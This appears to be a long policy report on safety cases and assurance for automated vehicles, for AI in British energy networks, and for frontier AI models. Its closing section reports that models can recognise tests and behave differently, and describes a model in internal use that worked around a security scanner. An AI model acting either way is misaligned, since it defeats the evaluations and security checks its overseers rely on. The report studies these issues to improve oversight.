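WP.29 adopted the same technical requirements twice because its members work under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement and relies mainly on type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

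Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. The regulation can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

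The GTR entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom among the 12 parties in favour, and records three abstentions. But a GTR does not bind any manufacturer until a country brings it into national law. Each party is expected to start that process, and must give WP.29 a written reason if it decides it cannot finish, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley says the United States "almost certainly" won't copy the text into its own rules. China has described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

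Recognition between countries saves manufacturers from repeating the same approval. However, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that when Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements would apply to authorities that only receive an approval, the United Kingdom replied that they would apply only to those that grant one. A poor assessment in one country could therefore put unsafe cars on sale in several others.

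### What counts as safe enough

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, quotes the draft GTR as requiring an automated driving system to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and "free from unreasonable safety risks".

A careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver used in Waymo's crash statistics. Suppose, as an invented example, that average drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and careful drivers have two. A fleet with three would beat the average but fall short of the careful-driver standard.

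There is no agreed way to measure a system against the careful driver. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this benchmark. One manufacturer might compare its system with a model of a driver who reacts within a certain time, while another might use evidence of the system's behaviour, such as the distance it keeps from cyclists. The guidance gives neither approach priority, so two manufacturers could meet the same benchmark with results that are not comparable.

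Under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of car electronics, a risk is "unreasonable" if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances, so some risk is allowed. A car that brakes as hard as it can and still hits someone who jumps in front of it might therefore pass. A car that often fails to notice wheelchair users probably shouldn't, even if it is safer than human drivers overall.

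### From the company's procedures to the road

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. It must first show that it has a safety management system, which is an organisation's standing arrangements for finding, controlling and monitoring risk. The system must cover the shuttle's whole life. Under the draft guidance, the authority checks that the company's safety policy covers its principles, the risks of its work, who is responsible for what, evidence of commitment and ways of involving staff. The requirements also extend to suppliers. If a new supplier began supplying the shuttle's cameras, the company would need a way to find out whether its safety claims still held.

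Auditors then examine these arrangements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's trade association, complained that the January draft set no frequency for audits and no clear qualifications for auditors. This gap matters because the value of an audit depends heavily on who carries it out.

Next, the manufacturer has to show that its test environments are credible. As with the digital twin of UK airspace, an error in the simulator, such as a snowy road with too much grip, would carry over into every result. The authority therefore assesses the simulator as well as the shuttle. The January draft even covered the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation software. The Alliance calls this too prescriptive and wants authorities to judge the simulator's output instead. Qualified people can build a bad simulator, but assessors can use the output only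 if they can compare it with real tests.

Those real tests take place on tracks and public roads. On a track, engineers can send a dummy pedestrian out from behind a parked ambulance as often as they like. Public roads add situations that the engineers didn't plan. Proposals for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, would have manufacturers test with a realistic range of users, not just engineers. If the shuttle had a collision during road testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause. If the driving system had contributed, approval would have to wait until the manufacturer showed that it had dealt with the problem.

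The rules do not specify how many tests are enough. For tests of the shuttle's fallback response (what it does when it can't continue normally), one proposal removed references to statistical methods from the explanation of "sufficient". The manufacturer would instead justify the number and choice of scenarios. This avoids an arbitrary figure, but lets a manufacturer present 20 successful stops without calculating how high the failure rate could still be. By the rule of three, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15 per cent.

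The safety case brings this evidence together. It describes the shuttle and its operational design domain, explains how the design deals with hazards, and sets out the claims, arguments and evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The manufacturer must also have an independent reviewer assess it, although it was unclear from the January draft whether that person could work for the manufacturer. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, partly because outside experts are scarce and would see trade secrets.

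The Alliance also objects that the draft mixes the argument that the shuttle is safe with the proof that it complies with specific rules, such as those on responding to emergency vehicles and avoiding unreasonable disruption to traffic. The distinction is useful because a shuttle could comply with all of these rules and still be dangerous outside the hospital, where confused or frail people often step into the road. The safety argument has to cover that danger separately.

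### Monitoring once the vehicle is in service

After approval, the manufacturer must notify authorities promptly of critical events, report serious ones in more detail soon afterwards, and send periodic reports on wider trends. The vehicle also records safety data so that investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

The thresholds for reporting are disputed. One definition in the January draft depended on whether someone needed medical attention, and the Alliance fears this could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another depended on whether the vehicle needed towing, but a driverless car may need a tow after a light knock to a sensor. Consumer Reports is more worried about missing context. It wants US reports to include the miles driven, whether the car had left its design domain and whether remote assistance was involved. Regulators need the mileage to judge whether ten crashes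 is a lot.

Crashes are rare, so the European Commission is also studying indicators that might give earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes Commission research using data that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, about as good as the newer sepsis alert. Like that alert, it would give many false alarms because the event it predicts is rare. A regulator could use it to detect that a fleet's safety is getting worse, but it would be of little use for predicting a particular crash.

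### What the assessor checks, and grounds for saying no

The authority audits the safety management system, assesses the test environments and reads the safety case. It may also run "confirmatory tests", though each country can decide whether to use them. The assessor can draw scenarios from the manufacturer's safety claims, and the tests may take place in simulation or go beyond the operational design domain. If the manufacturer claims that the shuttle stops when snow hides the lane markings, the assessor could cover the markings on a track and check whether the shuttle stops. If the shuttle kept driving, the manufacturer would have to change it or withdraw the claim.

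An authority can refuse approval even if the driving system has failed no tests. It could do so if nobody could show that the simulator was reliable, if a crash during testing remained unexplained, or if the safety management system was documented but not used in practice. The Alliance notes that the draft GTR set no deadline for a decision and no procedure for appeals, so an authority might also effectively refuse approval by delaying its decision for a very long time.

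Under the 1958 agreement, the authority that granted an approval must make sure the manufacturer corrects vehicles that do not conform, and it can withdraw the approval. Another country that discovers the problem can alert that authority and stop sales on its own territory. It is less clear how bad the in-service record has to be to trigger these measures. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only after its frequency and severity have been analyzed. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed explicitly linking monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval, which suggests that the adopted text leaves this link too vague.

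### The SELF DRIVE Act: a safety case on request

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February, would add a safety case to this system. A manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system without one, and NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the duty into a safety standard. The safety case would have to support the conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and include:

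- the hardware and software, including sensors, brakes, steering and backup systems
- the operational design domain and how the system drives within it
- the hazard analyses and other engineering methods
- the system's safety performance and the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used
- how the system anticipates and responds to a potential crash
- any lights or digital messages that warn other road users when the vehicle makes an emergency stop
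- how the vehicle meets a set of competencies, such as detecting pedestrians, responding to emergency vehicles, obeying local traffic law and resisting cyberattacks

This is a sensible outline for a vehicle, but neither the list nor the competencies mention remote assistance or fleet size, which seem to have mattered most for Waymo during the San Francisco blackout.

Manufacturers would have to give NHTSA the safety case only when it asked. Smart Cities Dive reported that at a January hearing on an earlier draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the requirements "problematic" because manufacturers wouldn't have to submit safety cases routinely. Still, a manufacturer that doesn't know when a request will come has to keep the document ready, and NHTSA can spend its engineers' time on the systems that worry it most. This approach works only if NHTSA asks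 fairly often and has staff who can understand the safety cases it receives.

The bill would also limit what states can regulate, which strengthens Brooks's objection. According to a legal analysis of the January draft, a state could not regulate a vehicle whose safety case was on file with NHTSA, though rules for vehicles already in use might survive. Local officials who know the streets could therefore lose authority over a vehicle because of a safety case that no official had read.

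Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12–11 to advance the bill on 10 February 2026. Debbie Dingell, who had co-written the draft, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

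### Great Britain: permission from a minister

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and must be satisfied that it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then takes responsibility for how the car drives and for making sure it continues to pass this test. The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This aim is close to the UN benchmark. However, authorisation is separate from type approval, so a UN approval could support an application without deciding it.

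The Act leaves the detailed evidence requirements to regulations. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case.

The government plans to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, ministers brought a narrower permit scheme forward to spring 2026. It covers pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver. The government may therefore learn from the first British services before it settles what a full application must contain, provided it collects the right data from them.

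### Who reads it, and what happens if it is wrong

| Question | UN Regulation No. 185 | SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the evidence? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The company that will answer for the driving |
| Which official reads it before sale or use? | The approval authority | None has to | Officials acting for the Secretary of State |
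| Must the company publish the safety case? | No | No | No |
| What prompts an update? | Changes to the system or its domain | Each new version | Anything that affects whether the car still passes the test |
| What if the evidence is wrong? | Correction or loss of approval | Investigation and possible recall | Suspension or loss of authorisation, and possible prosecution |

All three leave the company to make the argument, which is reasonable because it knows the system best. They differ most in who has to be convinced. Under the American bill, a company has to convince only itself, so a careful company could produce an excellent safety case, but a careless one could accept a weak one.

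None of them gives the public a right to see the argument. AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, wants companies to publish summaries that leave out trade secrets. A summary that gave the main claims, the fleet size and the assumptions about remote staff would have been useful to San Francisco's fire department. American courts can also order companies to hand over internal documents, and the Alliance fears that lawyers would use a company's safety analysis as an admission of fault. This could damage the safety cases, because engineers who expect their words to be read out in court have a reason not to write down their doubts.

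British law, by contrast, makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured. This probably encourages companies to be candid with the regulator, but it might also encourage them to send everything they have, which few people would read in full.

Every system has the practical problem of deciding when a software update requires a new or revised safety case. The American bill requires a safety case for each "version" but does not define the word. If every small software release counts, a company might need dozens of safety cases a year, most of them copies. If only major releases count, a company could change how its cars behave at dark traffic lights without revising its safety case. The UN group lists the threshold for updates as unfinished work. It might be better to require a revision whenever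 a change affects a claim or assumption in the safety case, which would also cover growth in the fleet.

### Whether the law should be this flexible

The main argument for a goal-based law is that nobody knows enough to write a detailed one. The *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), by the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposed safety case reports for low-speed automated vehicles because they would let manufacturers use different safety methods and still give the regulator a full record to examine. A goal-based law can also cover newer "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing what to do. A law that required a separate test of the part that recognises pedestrians would not fit these systems, but a manufacturer can still argue that the whole system is safe.

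Japan told the UN group in October that it is hard to see how end-to-end systems make their decisions and hard to find the cause of an accident. Because the regulation is flexible, assessors would have the least help from the law when judging the systems that are hardest to understand.

The Alliance claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft GTR envisages. It has an interest in avoiding reviews before sale and cites no survey of regulators, but it may be right, since it is hard to name a road authority with a large staff of simulation and machine-learning experts. An authority that can't challenge the argument in a safety case may check only that every section has been filled in. Consumer Reports has the same worry about the United States, where it says a safety case without independent assessment could become a "documentation exercise".

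The rules still need work. In October, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Manufacturers must meet the requirements that lack instructions, but it is unclear how anyone would check that they have.

This is a good reason to pay for more assessors and to add fixed requirements for familiar hazards, while keeping the safety case for the rest. The industry would probably accept some of this, since the Alliance asks for objective measures. Governments have started to propose such requirements. The European Commission wants manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and the United Kingdom has suggested possible requirements for what a car does when remote support should be available but isn't. Drafts of the first amendments are due by January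 2028 and the final versions by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, if a manufacturer omits a citywide blackout from its safety case, an assessor will have to notice the omission.

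## AI in energy networks: shared suppliers and failures that spread

An energy company in Britain can put an AI tool into its control room without AI-specific approval, whereas a car will need a minister's permission before it can drive itself. Lucy Yu, the government's AI champion for clean energy, drew on about 80 survey replies from technology suppliers, researchers and energy companies for her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Respondents reported using AI to run the grid, look after equipment, plan upgrades and support energy markets, though Yu describes its use as partial so far.

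The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand across Great Britain, has a programme, Project Volta, for using AI in its control room. According to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), some of NESO's AI tools are already useful in daily operation and others are still in development. NESO has good reason to want these tools, because the number of instructions it issued to balance the system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000.

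### Advice and automatic control

The government expects that in the near term AI will mainly support human decisions, for example with forecasts or recommended schedules. But AI can also control equipment directly, such as by setting when a battery charges or changing how much power a plant supplies during a cyberattack.

Advisory tools and automatic control need different evidence. If a tool only advises, the company can count the operator as a safeguard, provided it can show that operators reject bad recommendations. Automatic control needs a different safeguard, such as a separate device that disconnects the battery when local voltage leaves a fixed range. The company then needs evidence about that device, which is usually much simpler than the AI and easier to test.

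An advisory tool can end up controlling a network without anyone deciding that it should. An operator can think about one recommendation every five minutes, but at 40 a minute can only let them through, so the tool effectively controls the network. The government worries that operators could be formally responsible for decisions they have no real chance to examine. It suggests shadow operation and a gradual transfer of responsibility. Yu's final review, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (September 2026), also makes recommendations on governing greater autonomy.

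### What Ofgem asks and what it leaves voluntary

Ofgem regulates energy companies in Great Britain. In May 2026, it published the second edition of its guidance on AI, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)*. It wants AI to be safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and describes good practice in governance, risk and staff skills. A company that followed the guidance for the electricity-balancing tool would:

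- make named people accountable for the tool, from the board down
- compare it with conventional software before choosing AI
- assess the risks and list the ways the tool could fail or mislead people
- test it together with the equipment and staff around it
- plan how to carry on, and recover, when it fails
- watch for changes in the tool or in the conditions it works in

Ofgem thinks it may be impossible to determine how uncertain an AI component's output is, so the surrounding system will have to provide much of the reliability. For the balancing tool, another year of work on forecast accuracy may therefore be worth less than a good check on its recommendations and a control room that can work without the tool.

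This guidance is not compulsory. The binding duties are in companies' licences, the rules for wholesale energy markets, competition law and the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its turnover for breaching licence conditions or competition law, and it will not accept the use of AI as an excuse. Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade association, took the draft of the first edition to mean that failing to follow the guidance should not in itself lead to compliance action. That seems a fair reading, although Ofgem may consider whether a company followed recognised standards when judging whether it met its legal duties.

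Ofgem prefers to regulate outcomes because detailed rules would have to cover every situation, which is very difficult when the technology changes so quickly. Regulating outcomes works well for frequent problems. If an AI system sends out wrong bills, customers complain and Ofgem soon has something to investigate. But for rare failures, a regulator needs evidence before anything goes wrong, because a company that has never practised running its control room without AI may show no bad outcome for ten years and then have a blackout.

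Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input open from 17 June to 12 August, asked companies how they show that their AI works as intended and how rigorous the evidence should be for safety-critical uses. Early conversations had suggested that the industry has no shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient, and few ways to monitor AI in real time. Ofgem also wants assurance to cover how failures could spread between connected systems.

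The call for input lists possible methods, including risk assessments, stress tests, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), independent audits and incident reports. The list, which is not meant to be complete, does not mention assurance cases. A company could therefore collect every item on it without explaining in writing why together they show that the network will keep enough power in reserve. Ofgem does name AMLAS, the York method for machine learning, among the frameworks it keeps under review.

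Ofgem has since opened a consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, on introducing good practice guidance. The term "good practice" suggests that this guidance would also be voluntary. Ofgem is also going ahead with its *AI technical sandbox*, where companies can test AI under supervision before using it on a live network. The government's wider strategy will take longer. In June, Yu expected it before the end of 2026, but the energy minister, Martin McCluskey, later promised it for "next year" in a speech on the government's vision.

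It is unclear whether stricter requirements would slow companies down. Yu found that uncertainty about assurance already makes some companies avoid AI that is technically ready. Meeting a clear requirement costs money, but the company knows when it has done enough.

### The NIST framework

Ofgem also keeps an American framework under review. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

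- **Govern:** the company decides who is responsible for AI risks, how much risk it will accept and how it will deal with suppliers.
- **Map:** it describes what the tool is for, whom it could affect, which outside products it relies on and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** it tests the tool against those risks and tracks them over time.
- **Manage:** it decides whether to use the tool at all, deals with the most serious risks first, and prepares to respond, recover or switch the tool off.

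Governing continues throughout, and the company repeats mapping, measuring and managing as the tool or its surroundings change. For the balancing tool, the company would map the frozen weather feed as a danger, measure how far the recommendations drift when the feed freezes, and manage the danger with a rule that withholds the recommendations after five minutes.

Mapping supplies the context and hazards for an assurance case, and measuring supplies the evidence. But the NIST framework doesn't require an argument that connects them to a claim, and it leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. Two network companies could both follow it conscientiously and accept very different chances of a blackout.

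NIST now plans a version for critical infrastructure, which it calls a "profile". Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline what it will cover in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note dated 7 April. They invite operators and suppliers to join working sessions and comment on possible drafts, but give no date for a draft. Three of the needs they list matter especially for energy networks.

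Graceful degradation means that a system loses its abilities gradually as conditions get worse. If the balancing tool lost half its weather stations, it could widen its margins, recommend more reserve and tell the operators why. Sheh and Stanley want such systems to alert human supervisors as they degrade. Without an alert, the tool's recommendations would look as good to the operators as they did before the stations were lost.

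Fail-safe operation means that a system enters a harmless state when it can't continue. The balancing tool could stop showing recommendations, and the operators would return to their ordinary schedule. A safe state is harder to find for automatic control. Suppose 1,000 batteries, each supplying one megawatt, run on the same software, which switches a battery off when it loses contact with its supplier. Switching off is safe for one battery, but if all of them lose contact at once, the network suddenly loses 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces. Reducing each battery's output over several minutes might be safer, but engineers would have to test this on a model of the whole network.

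Visibility across the supply chain means the operator can find out what is inside the product it buys and who provides each part. Sheh and Stanley mention "AI bills of materials", which are inventories of a system's components, such as its models, data and software. Without an inventory, the operator cannot tell which of its tools would fail together, though having one does not show that any component is good.

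### Assuring a model that somebody else built

Most organisations running critical infrastructure buy AI rather than build it, according to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026). Buckley works for techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The buyer may never see the training data or the model's code, and the supplier may replace the model overnight. Yet Ofgem holds that a company "cannot outsource responsibility or accountability" for safety. The company therefore has to argue that a system is safe without being able to inspect an important part of it.

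Some of the evidence has to come from the supplier, and Ofgem suggests that buyers secure it through their contracts. The rest depends on the buyer's own network and staff. For the balancing tool, the work might divide like this:

| Question | What the supplier could pass on | What the network company must produce |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is it? | Results for each version, by season and weather, including the worst errors | A replay of its own records, including days the supplier has never seen |
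| How does it fail? | Known faults, and the conditions the tool was not built for | Simulator sessions that show whether operators notice and respond |
| What does it rely on? | A list of models, data feeds, cloud regions and subcontractors | A list of its other tools that rely on the same ones |
| What has changed? | Advance notice, version numbers and the reason for each change | Its own tests before a new version goes live, and a way back to the old one |
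| What if it stops? | A history of outages and how long each one lasted | A timed exercise in running the network without it |

The supplier can reuse its half of the table for every customer, which techUK recommends to save both sides money. But the evidence applies to a new customer only as far as its circumstances match those of the test. If the model was tested on the flat, windy east coast, a network company in the Scottish Highlands would have to show that its own weather, lines and power stations are similar enough, or repeat the test.

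Suppliers will not always cooperate, because they have trade secrets and a small network company is a minor customer for a large cloud provider. The company can still do a good deal by itself. For example, it could run the same 500 past situations through the tool every night. Some models' answers vary slightly from one run to the next, so the company would have to allow for that. If the answers change by more than this but the version number stays the same, the supplier has altered something without saying so. The test works best if the company keeps the situations secret, because the supplier could otherwise tune the model to them.

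A stronger method is to make the safety argument depend less on the model. The company could write a short conventional program that blocks any recommendation that would leave less reserve than the output of the largest power station then running. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than an AI model. The company could then claim that no recommendation that breaches this limit reaches an operator, whatever the model produces. That claim would still hold after a change of model, which is especially useful when the supplier controls the updates. The program would not stop recommendations that are safe but needlessly expensive. It also needs its own source of data, because if it relied on the tool's wind forecast, one frozen feed would cause errors in both.

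Contracts also give limited protection against changes to a vendor's suppliers. A vendor can promise a network company 60 days' notice of any change to its product, but it may have built that product on a model from another company, which has promised the network company nothing. If that model is withdrawn, the vendor has to move to a new one whether or not the network company has finished its tests. A buyer should therefore ask how long each underlying model will remain available, and keep a way to operate without it.

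### A fault in Virginia

The government gives the example of one cloud provider running the optimisation systems of both NESO and the major generators, a danger that no single buyer can control. An interruption could spread from one to the other, so NESO might lose its recommendations just as the power stations lost the software that helps them respond. In the San Francisco blackout, one event overwhelmed one company's fleet, but a failure at a shared provider could disable companies that have no other connection.

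Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned in January 2024 about relying on a handful of huge cloud companies. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, they write that several large outages have since demonstrated the risk. A well-documented one began at Amazon Web Services late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. According to Amazon, a slow copy of the program that maintains its internal address book replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and a second copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left one of Amazon's main databases in Virginia without an address, so other software couldn't find it.

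Engineers had to repair the list by hand. The database was reachable again in just under three hours, but further faults followed, including trouble starting new servers. The main disruption lasted about 14 hours. Snapchat failed, as did services at Lloyds Bank and the tax authority in Britain, even though the fault was across the Atlantic.

Amazon ran several copies of the program so that one could fail without harm, but the fault came from the way the copies interacted. A company that had asked only whether its provider kept spare copies would have been reassured, but it would have learned more by asking which of its tools depended on the provider's data centers in Virginia.

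AI also depends on the networks it helps to run. Pendleton and colleagues point out that it needs data centres, the power and water that supply them, and telecommunications to carry the results. Data centres usually have batteries and generators, so they can keep running through a short power cut. The mobile masts and exchanges between the data centre and the control room may stop working sooner. After a widespread blackout, a network company would have to restart power stations in a careful order, possibly with no connection to its cloud provider. Its restart plan should therefore work without any tool that needs that connection, and the company should practise the plan without those tools.

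### How a shared provider defeats two backups

Suppose a control room has a main forecasting tool and two backups, all from different vendors. Each is out of action 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at the same moment is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That comes to about 32 seconds a year. When the main tool fails, the chance that neither backup works is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

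Now suppose that all three vendors rent computers from the same cloud provider, whose outages account for a fifth of each tool's lost time. The provider is then down for 0.2 per cent of the year. Each tool is still out of action 1 per cent of the time, so nothing in any vendor's record looks different. Let c be the chance that the provider is down, and q the chance that a tool fails for its own reasons while the provider is working:

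c = 0.002

q = (0.01 − 0.002) ÷ 0.998 ≈ 0.008

P(all three down) = c + (1 − c) × q³ ≈ 0.002 + 0.0000005 ≈ 0.002

The control room would have no tool for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 32 seconds. When the main tool failed, there would be a one in five chance that both backups had failed too. Almost all of this result comes from c, so moving one backup to another provider would help a lot, while adding a fourth tool on the same provider would make almost no difference.

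| Arrangement | Time each year with no tool |
|---|---|
| Three vendors, three providers | About 32 seconds |
| Three vendors, one provider | About 17.5 hours |
| Main tool and one backup on one provider, second backup elsewhere | About 11 minutes |

The 32-second figure isn't credible, because tools on three different providers can still share a weather feed, a software update or a telephone line, and a bad storm can cut the connections just when operators most need forecasts. The calculation is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting actual downtime. It also suggests that the second backup doesn't have to be very good, so a cheap option would be a simple forecasting model on a computer in the control room's building. This might be less accurate than the cloud tools, but operators would only need it for a few hours. The government also raises the possibility of lighter,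 local systems for some uses.

Backups can also work perfectly and be wrong together. If two vendors adapt the same underlying model, or train on the same weather data, their forecasts will tend to miss in the same direction. Suppose each forecast is typically wrong by 300 megawatts, and the company averages the two. The typical error of the average is:

300 × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. With unrelated errors, averaging cuts the typical error to 212 megawatts. With a correlation of 0.9, it is still 292, so the second forecast adds almost nothing. Worse, an operator who sees two forecasts agree will probably trust them more, which makes a shared error harder to notice than an outage. The company can estimate ρ by comparing the vendors' errors on past days, without inspecting either model, though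 a few hundred ordinary days may be a poor guide to the errors in a rare storm.

### Who is proposing more assurance

The UK government wants independent firms to do more of this checking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) argues that outside firms can verify claims about AI and help companies that lack the skills. The department counted 524 companies in the UK's assurance market, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent assurers were only a small part of it. The plan includes an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. Buckley reports that a consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT, has begun work to make assurance a profession, and that the National Physical Laboratory has opened a centre for AI measurement.

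The roadmap is partly a plan for economic growth. The department believes the assurance market could be worth more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down. A government that hopes to sell assurance abroad has a reason to want a lot of it, but not necessarily a reason to want assurance that sometimes stops a project.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the government's AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. The paper also argues that some of this work needs domestic firms. Certification would help a network company that can't tell a good assessor from a bad one. But a British assessor would get only the access to a foreign supplier's model that the supplier chose to give,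 so the requirements would have to cover access as well as skill.

In its paper of 30 November 2026, techUK asks the government to map where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it, to add AI to existing incident reporting systems, and to have regulators publish shared expectations. It would leave AI in infrastructure to the existing sector regulators and does not want the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, to become a law on AI governance. This preference is unsurprising because techUK's members include companies that would have to comply with any new law. The proposed map is more persuasive because it would expose those same companies to more scrutiny.

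Three days later, Pendleton and colleagues argued for acting before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course costs too much. They compared the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They think there is now enough investment in AI to pay for making it resilient. That may be true of the large AI companies, but a small water or electricity company would probably pass its share of the cost on to customers.

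DNV, which advises energy companies and certifies their equipment, published a paper in May on "digital trust" in energy networks. World Oil's *DNV warns AI scaling in energy networks requires digital trust* (2026) quotes a DNV executive as saying that expanding AI without assurance creates "new and very real risks". The risks are real, but DNV sells assurance and so has an interest in recommending it. That interest is a reason to ask what each audit would find that the network company could not find itself.

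An outside audit of one company would struggle to find that other companies depend on the same provider. The auditor might see three tools on one cloud and recommend moving a backup, but could not see that the neighbouring network, two large generators and a company managing thousands of car chargers had all chosen the same cloud. Ofgem is better placed because it regulates many of these companies. It could ask each of them for a list of suppliers, down to the cloud region, and compare the lists. Companies that share a provider could then practise operating without it on the same evening.

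## General-purpose AI models: safety cases for systems with many uses

Many of a network company's AI tools might be built on the same few general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of other companies develop these models, and sell the same model to control rooms, law firms and students. Several of these developers have promised or begun safety cases for their most capable models, which they call "frontier" models. They borrowed the method from industries where engineers know what a machine is for before they build it, so it fits general-purpose models awkwardly.

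### One model, thousands of uses

A sepsis alert has one use, so a hospital can write down the patients and conditions it is meant for. A general-purpose model has no single operational design domain. One hospital might use it to summarise notes, translate leaflets and write laboratory software, and its developer may not know about any of these uses. A score of 98 per cent on a set of medical questions is an average over a mixture that doesn't match the questions asked in any real hospital. Developers therefore tend to make claims about a few very serious harms, such as help with biological weapons, rather than about ordinary use.

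Developers also discover much of what a model can do only after training it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that a new model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company confirmed this on 1 September, after more tests. What a model can do also depends on how people set it up. OpenAI has had 10,000 AI agents work together on one mathematical problem, and a test of a single agent would be a poor guide to what such a group can do.

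A third difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Tate suggested that physicians did this in trials of medical imaging software, but here the system under test changes its own behaviour. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of outside testing. Its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' behaviour is affected by their awareness of being evaluated. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, running ten times as many tests will produce the same good score and no more information about real use.

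Some problems appear once people give a model real work. OpenAI describes a model in internal use that took a series of steps to get around a security scanner. Both its reasoning and its messages to the user described this openly. Each step could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned incidents like this into new tests. Those tests should catch the same workaround but might miss a different one.

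### The 2024 template: arguing that a model is not able

One way around these difficulties is to argue that a model could not cause a particular disaster even if somebody wanted it to. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an argument from inability. It distinguishes this from arguments that safeguards would contain the model (control), that the model would behave well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), and that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference).

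In November 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set it out in the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation. With a power company as an invented target, the argument would run like this:

1. The top claim is that the model does not have abilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
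2. The developer lists "risk models", which are ways in which somebody could do serious damage with the model's help. In one of them, a criminal with little technical skill uses it to break into a control room.
3. For each risk model, the developer chooses "proxy tasks" that stand in for the real attack, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a copy of the control room's server.
4. The developer specifies the test conditions, including the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and how much a person may help.
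5. The test results are the evidence. If the model fails the proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it could not do the real thing.

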